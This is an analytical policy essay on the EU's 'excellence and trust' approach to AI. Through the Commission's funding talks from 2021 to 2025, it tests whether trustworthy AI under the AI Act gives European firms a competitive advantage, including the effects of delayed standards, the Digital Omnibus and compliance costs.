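The revised Coordinated Plan came out about four months late, on the same day as the proposed law. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) replaces the two ecosystems with four aims: create the conditions for AI, such as data and computing power; support it "from the lab to the market"; ensure that it works for people; and lead in selected sectors, such as health and farming. Trust is one chapter under the third aim, alongside those on skills and international promotion. The Commission proposed spending at least €1 billion a year on AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, its research and deployment programmes for 2021 to 2027.

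Huet discussed these aims on 22 June 2021 at a webinar that the Commission held with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Kilian Gross, head of the Commission's AI policy unit, was to explain how national strategies reflected "Excellence and Trust", according to the agenda, *National AI Strategies in Europe* (2021). Huet then joined officials from Denmark, Germany, Portugal, Slovakia and Hungary in a session called "How is Europe shaping excellence and trust in AI?".

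In *How is Europe shaping excellence and trust in AI?*, Huet grouped common features of the national strategies under the four aims. She put data sharing and broadband under the first aim and investment in start-ups under the second. The third covered education, retraining, legislation, ethics oversight bodies, AI certificates and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new technology under official supervision. The fourth covered public services, climate change and the response to COVID-19.

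The exercise showed that national plans covered the same subjects as the EU's plan, but not whether they worked, since Huet's slides name no countries and contain no spending figures or results. In the White Paper, the Commission had worried that national rules might split the single market, and cited a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme as signs of this. Huet's slides instead present certificates and national legislation as part of the common direction. Her remedy for scattered efforts was EU funding, which would help countries "join forces".

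### "A balanced approach to AI", October 2021

On 27 October 2021, Huet presented excellence and trust to roboticists under the heading "A balanced approach to AI". She described excellence as faster development and use of AI, and trust as a "risk-based and proportionate" approach to regulation. The same slide includes the EU's data strategy, which is intended to make more data available.

"Balanced" changes the emphasis of the White Paper. If rules create trust and trust increases demand, the two ecosystems reinforce each other and there is little to balance. The word suggests instead that regulation imposes a burden that support for industry should offset. Huet may have meant only that the Commission was doing both. But the burden was real for an audience that builds machines, and she marked "Implications for Robotics" beside the rule on safety components. Her examples of high risk were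 recruitment and medical devices.

Three slides dealt with the proposed rules, and most of the others with funding and the new AI, data and robotics partnership, which the Commission had promised in the White Paper. Huet urged roboticists to join the partnership, work with specialists in AI and data, and attract the industries that would use their robots. Projects funded under the calls she presented had to set aside a task for working with the partnership and share their results on the AI-on-demand platform.

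Other White Paper actions had become programmes by then, sometimes in a different form. The Commission had wanted one lighthouse centre because European research was too scattered, but Huet advertised networks of existing centres as the "pillars of the European AI lighthouse". A network is easier to agree on than a single site, but it leaves the institutes scattered. Environmental well-being, absent from the binding requirements, reappeared in a call for AI and robotics that reduce waste and emissions. A separate call on her list covered reducing AI's own energy use.

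### Research in support of regulation, May 2022

By 11 May 2022 Huet was head of the unit. She opened her funding talk, *Towards a European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*, with both ecosystems, under the old slogan "AI for Good and for ALL". She went through the risk levels and high-risk requirements before turning to funding. According to a note on the slide, the levels are "not mutually exclusive". If the recruitment program also interviewed applicants as a chatbot, for example, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements and tell applicants that they were talking to a machine.

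Huet then described one purpose of research under Horizon Europe as "technology to support the regulatory framework", with bias, transparency, robustness and security as examples. Research funding would thus support the trust side of the policy too. The proposed law states what a system must achieve but leaves most technical methods to standards and developers. The recruitment program's training data must be representative, for instance, but its developer still needs a way to measure whether the program ranks equally qualified women below men, and a way to correct it. The employer needs the scores explained in terms a recruiter can understand. Research can supply such methods, and standards bodies can then turn them into common tests.

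Research may also affect how strict the law is in practice. The European Commission wrote that high-risk AI should be accurate and robust "in accordance with the generally acknowledged state of the art". If nobody has a good method for making a certain kind of system robust, a developer can hardly be at fault for not using one. Once researchers find a method and others accept it, developers have to do more to comply with the same wording.

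Some of the funding matched this purpose. The calls Huet had listed in October 2021 included one on gender, race and other biases in AI, and one on "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency". Other support matched it less well. In the White Paper, the Commission had wanted testing centres to make independent audits of AI possible. The facilities Huet presented in May 2022 were for trying out new products in realistic conditions. They covered healthcare, food and farming, manufacturing, cities, and AI that runs on local devices, but not recruitment. Of the five calls she advertised for that year, three concerned industry and robots, one would expand the network of research centres, and one was about people and AI working together, including "trustworthy hybrid decision-support". The last could help a recruiter decide when to overrule the program, but none of the five was specifically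 about bias.

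## Trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage, tested against events to 2026

By 2022 Huet was advertising research that could help companies comply with the AI Act. The Commission had long claimed that trustworthiness would also help them sell. When the 2019 guidelines came out, Andrus Ansip said that ethical AI could become "a competitive advantage for Europe", according to *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019). For that to happen, five things have to be true:

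1. Distrust keeps people and firms from using AI.
2. Rules and standards make AI trustworthy and let buyers see that it is.
3. Buyers who trust AI want more of it.
4. European suppliers gain more from this than foreign ones do.
5. The gain is larger than the cost of compliance.

### Who made the argument

In its White Paper, the European Commission called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of AI and predicted that clear rules would build trust and "therefore speed up the uptake of the technology". Margrethe Vestager, the Commission executive vice-president who presented the AI Act, said in remarks carried by Microsoft that Europe aimed to become world class in AI by using it more, "because we can trust it". The Commission made its clearest statement about European suppliers in the *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, a programme for computing power, data, skills and wider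 use of AI. It wrote that the AI Act ensures AI of the highest quality, "a selling point for European providers".

None of these passages compares the gain with the cost. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, came closest when she said in the CSIS interview that there is "no tradeoff between innovation and regulation".

Parts of the argument appear on Huet's slides. In 2018 she listed public acceptance among Europe's challenges, and her 2019 slide on safety standards mentioned a competitive advantage. In May 2022 she put two research calls under the funding programme's own heading, "Leadership in AI based on trust". The objective under that heading, which Innovation Israel's *Leadership in AI based on trust* reproduces, combines European "sovereignty" in AI with technologies that industries and citizens will trust. Her slides do not explain how trust would lead to leadership or mention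 the cost of compliance.

### Does distrust hold back uptake?

European firms took up AI quickly between 2023 and 2025, although the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply. In *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, a market analysis for the Big Data Value Association, Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) cite Eurostat figures showing that the share of firms with at least ten employees using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024. Eurostat's figure for 2025 was 20%. Byrne and colleagues attribute much of the growth to ready-made tools such as ChatGPT, which made it easier for firms to start.

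They group the remaining barriers under skills, data, the cost and complexity of compliance, and investment, with no heading for distrust. In a 2024 survey they cite, 78% of managers at EU financial firms said their teams lacked some of the abilities needed to integrate generative AI.

People also use AI that they do not fully trust. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covering 47 countries, 66% of respondents used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Many Europeans also choose foreign products. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compared user numbers at a January 2026 debate of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and civil society. He said that the American chatbot ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Europe's best models had users "in the low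 millions", according to the EESC's *Apply AI Strategy*. A product manager at the Luxembourg bank BIL, quoted in ITnation's *The EU AI Act, unpacked* (2026), said that customers of its virtual assistant "expect ChatGPT-quality answers".

Trust probably matters more where mistakes can do serious harm. Byrne and colleagues write that companies invest more readily when they see AI working reliably in safety-critical settings, but they give no figures. The research organisation GovAI argued in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that proportionate rules might also protect the whole industry, because accidents and misuse could undermine the trust AI companies need. Yearly adoption figures are a poor test of this benefit, because they don't show which accidents the rules prevented. Distrust may slow the use of AI in hospitals, but there is little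 sign that it is "a main factor" across the economy, which is how the Commission described it in 2020.

### Missing standards and the Digital Omnibus

A buyer usually cannot inspect an AI system, so trustworthiness can help sell it only if there is some visible proof of quality. Technical standards are supposed to help provide that proof. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Regulators then presume that the company meets the legal duties the standard covers. The developer of a recruitment program, for example, could follow a standard on training data instead of working out alone what "representative" means.

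These standards are late. In August 2025 Sioli told CSIS that the Commission was still assessing the progress of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, and that some companies wanted a postponement because they did not expect the standards in time. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. On the same day, a speaker at Danish Standards' *AI Governance and Standards Summit* (2025) in Copenhagen showed a slide headed "AI Act = EU Competitive Advantage".

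The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, including recruitment software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The adopted law fixes these dates. The Commission had proposed them as the latest possible dates, with an earlier start if standards and guidance were ready, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

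The EU added some restrictions while loosening others. Two new prohibitions come into force on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendments also give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement and make it easier to process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Because of the delay, the main test of the competitive-advantage argument has not begun. No developer of recruitment software has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements, so sales figures cannot show whether meeting them attracts customers. The requests for postponement are also some evidence against the argument, since a company that expected compliance to win it business would have had a reason to keep the original date. The companies that asked for more time evidently expected compliance to cost them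 more than it brought in, at least until they had standards to follow.

The market for AI governance and risk management tools has already grown. Byrne and colleagues put worldwide sales at about $2.1 billion in 2023, and they say that the EU has a notable share because companies are preparing for the AI Act. But any law with penalties can create demand for help in obeying it, so these sales do not show that customers prefer AI that complies. Byrne and colleagues found no independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI itself.

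### Foreign suppliers under the same rules

Even if customers come to prefer trustworthy AI, European firms will not necessarily gain an advantage over foreign ones. In the White Paper, the Commission considered it "paramount" that the requirements apply to everyone who supplies AI in the EU, wherever they are established. Otherwise a foreign company could undercut European ones by skipping the safeguards. But under this rule, an American recruitment program sold in Germany will carry the same CE mark as a German one, so the mark will not help an employer tell which is more trustworthy.

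Something similar has already happened with general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Their developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Sioli said that more than 25 companies had signed by August 2025, including the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the French company Mistral. American firms also help write the European standards.

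European companies might still gain outside the EU, if customers there value compliance and local rivals do not offer it. This depends partly on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries because global companies adopt them everywhere or foreign governments copy them. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of GovAI argued in 2022 that the AI Act would probably have such an effect in some areas, especially on large American companies with high-risk systems. If they are right, European firms will face fewer conflicting rules abroad. But their biggest competitors will also be selling compliant AI there, so the Brussels effect would protect European firms from being undercut without putting them ahead.

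Defenders of the argument have three replies, the first of which is legal certainty. Sioli pointed out that without the AI Act there might be "27 AI Acts", one for each member state. Lahlou (2025), in a note on AI and science, similarly calls regulation a possible asset because it gives businesses predictability. A single set of rules helps foreign suppliers too, but it may help small European ones more, since a large American company can more easily pay lawyers in every country. This is a good argument for one law instead of many, whether or not customers care about trust.

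Another reply is that Europe is strong in industrial markets, where buyers want reliability. In the White Paper, the Commission wrote that Europe produced more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots. It also cited a survey in which over half of Europe's top manufacturers used AI in production, compared with 30% in Japan and 28% in the United States. Reddel told the EESC that Europe could repeat in AI the success of ASML's chip-making machines and Airbus's aircraft. These examples show that dependable engineering can win world markets. However, Airbus's foreign rivals must also satisfy European aviation safety rules, so the rules alone cannot explain its success. A European robot maker may well benefit from its reputation, but that reputation existed before the AI Act.

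Byrne and colleagues also say that early exposure to the law gives European firms a "first-mover" advantage. A company that has already documented its data and tested for bias should find later markets easier to enter. But foreign companies that sell in the EU are preparing for the same deadlines, and the Omnibus gives everyone more time to catch up.

The EU can favour its own suppliers more directly, by restricting who may sell to public bodies. In the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission called for a "European preference" in public purchasing for critical sectors and technologies. Huet's unit presented a call of this kind, which opened on 15 April 2025, six days after the plan, and offered €21 million to help public administrations buy generative AI. Huet, Zeppa and Zaunseder told applicants in *GnAI for Public Administration Info Day & Digital Participatory Forum* that they had to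 use European solutions that fully comply with the AI Act. The call excludes companies from most countries outside the EU. It also excludes EU-based companies under foreign control, unless the country where they are established guarantees that they do not threaten security or strategic autonomy.

An American supplier could therefore meet every requirement of the AI Act and still be ineligible. There may be good security reasons for this, but the advantage comes from ownership, not from meeting the Act's requirements. Huet and colleagues' measures of success include time and money saved, public employees' satisfaction, and the number of other administrations that copy the projects. They do not include whether citizens trust the systems or the systems' error rates.

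### The cost of compliance

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that the requirements would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value. The organisation using the system might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission made these forecasts before the law was final. The burden is heavier for small companies, which have fewer sales over which to spread fixed costs. No comparable figure exists for how much more European firms would sell because of trust, so nobody can say that the gain exceeds the cost.

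Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case that EU rules are too burdensome. In *The future of European competitiveness*, a report that von der Leyen had requested, he argued in September 2024 that inconsistent and restrictive regulation hinders innovative companies as they try to grow. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and cited the AI Act's additional duties for the most powerful general-purpose models as an example of excessive caution. He mostly criticised how rules accumulate and overlap, and he did not measure the effect of the AI Act, which had been in force for only a month.

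Sioli blames Europe's lag in AI on fragmented markets, including capital markets, and the lack of anything like Silicon Valley, not on regulation. Draghi had also complained about fragmentation and scarce capital. Sioli estimated that about 90% of the AI market falls outside the AI Act's rules. If that is right, the act can hardly be holding most European AI companies back, but it can't give most of them a selling point either, because an unregulated product has no conformity assessment to advertise.

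Byrne and colleagues call it "uncertain" whether compliance will become a market advantage. They say rules can raise confidence but also create costs and slow experimentation. Yet they also recommend spreading a "clear, deliberate message" that trust offers a competitive advantage, which suggests that even sympathetic experts treat the idea partly as something to promote.

The EESC was more confident. In January 2026 it adopted an opinion supporting the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's October 2025 plan to get more businesses and public services to use AI. It wanted Europe to make reliability and trustworthiness its defining strengths. It also asked for lighter administrative requirements, simpler access to funding, and public purchasing that supports European AI. These requests fit the evidence better than the slogan does, because they are based on the assumption that trustworthy firms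 will still need help to compete.

### Huet's talks of 2024 and 2025

Huet's talks from this period are almost entirely about that help. One slide deck, *GenAI4EU*, matches a session at an online information day for start-ups on 6 November 2024. The organiser, the European Innovation Council (2024), posted both the slides and a recording, which is rare for Huet's talks. The GenAI4EU initiative funds generative AI "made in EU" for industry, science and public services.

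On one slide Huet asked "Ecosystem of Excellence, what next?" and answered with plans for a strategy to spread AI and a European AI research council. No slide gives next steps for the ecosystem of trust, which appears only in a diagram that lists the AI Act as its content. The funding she listed included €50 million for large AI models and €15 million for "Explainable and Robust AI". She also took a list of ten priority sectors, such as energy and health, from the Draghi report, but the slides do not mention Draghi's criticism of EU regulation.

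Huet's other talk has a more pointed title, "European Way to Artificial Intelligence? From Regulation to Investment". She was scheduled to give fifteen minutes of opening remarks at a workshop in Bucharest on 9 September 2025 (ENFIELD, 2025). The slides were probably several months old by then, since they announce information days in May. In one diagram, *European Way to Artificial Intelligence* again reduces trust to the AI Act, which it surrounds with research networks, testing facilities, innovation hubs and investment funds.

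Most of the deck explains the AI Continent Action Plan. Huet described "AI Factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers, and up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The Commission hoped to mobilise €20 billion for the gigafactories. The plan's fifth part, which covers AI Act compliance and simpler rules, has no slide of its own.

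Huet then listed five forthcoming research calls worth €170 million:

| Call | Budget |
|---|---|
| Generative AI for robotics and industrial automation, "robust and trustworthy" | €85 million |
| Generative AI for medicines, aerospace and telecoms | €45 million |
| Better learning methods for general-purpose AI | €30 million |
| Assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | €7 million |
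| A central hub for GenAI4EU | €3 million |

Only the €7 million call, about 4% of the total, is specifically about assessing AI. Adding the robotics call raises the share to 54%, but its title does not show how the money will be split between making robots trustworthy and making them more capable. The budget is therefore weak evidence about the Commission's priorities.

The simplest explanation for why trust has a small place in these talks is that Huet works in a funding unit, since most of her 2018 slides were about funding too. Other units of the AI Office handle the rules, and the safety unit alone had more than 40 of the office's 140-plus employees in June 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU also still pays for research on trust. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) describes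 six such projects, including one that will test explainable AI in recruitment.

But Huet's job does not fully explain the difference between the talks, because she already had it in May 2022. Her talk then was also about funding, but she first covered the AI Act's rules in some detail. In Bucharest she spoke to researchers who had come to discuss transparency and human oversight, but her slides had only one box for the AI Act. Part of the difference may be that the law was a new proposal in 2022 and familiar by 2025. Part of it follows a similar shift in the Commission's attention. Kolbe writes in *Apply AI Strategy* that the Commission's new strategy "shifts the focus from regulation to application". Kolbe drafted the EESC's opinion and supports the change.

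The Omnibus is better evidence of a policy change than any of Huet's slides because it altered the law, but it postponed the high-risk requirements without abandoning them. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was still trying to increase competitiveness while keeping strict rules, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The Commission has kept both "excellence and trust" as goals, but since 2024 it has put more of its effort into excellence.
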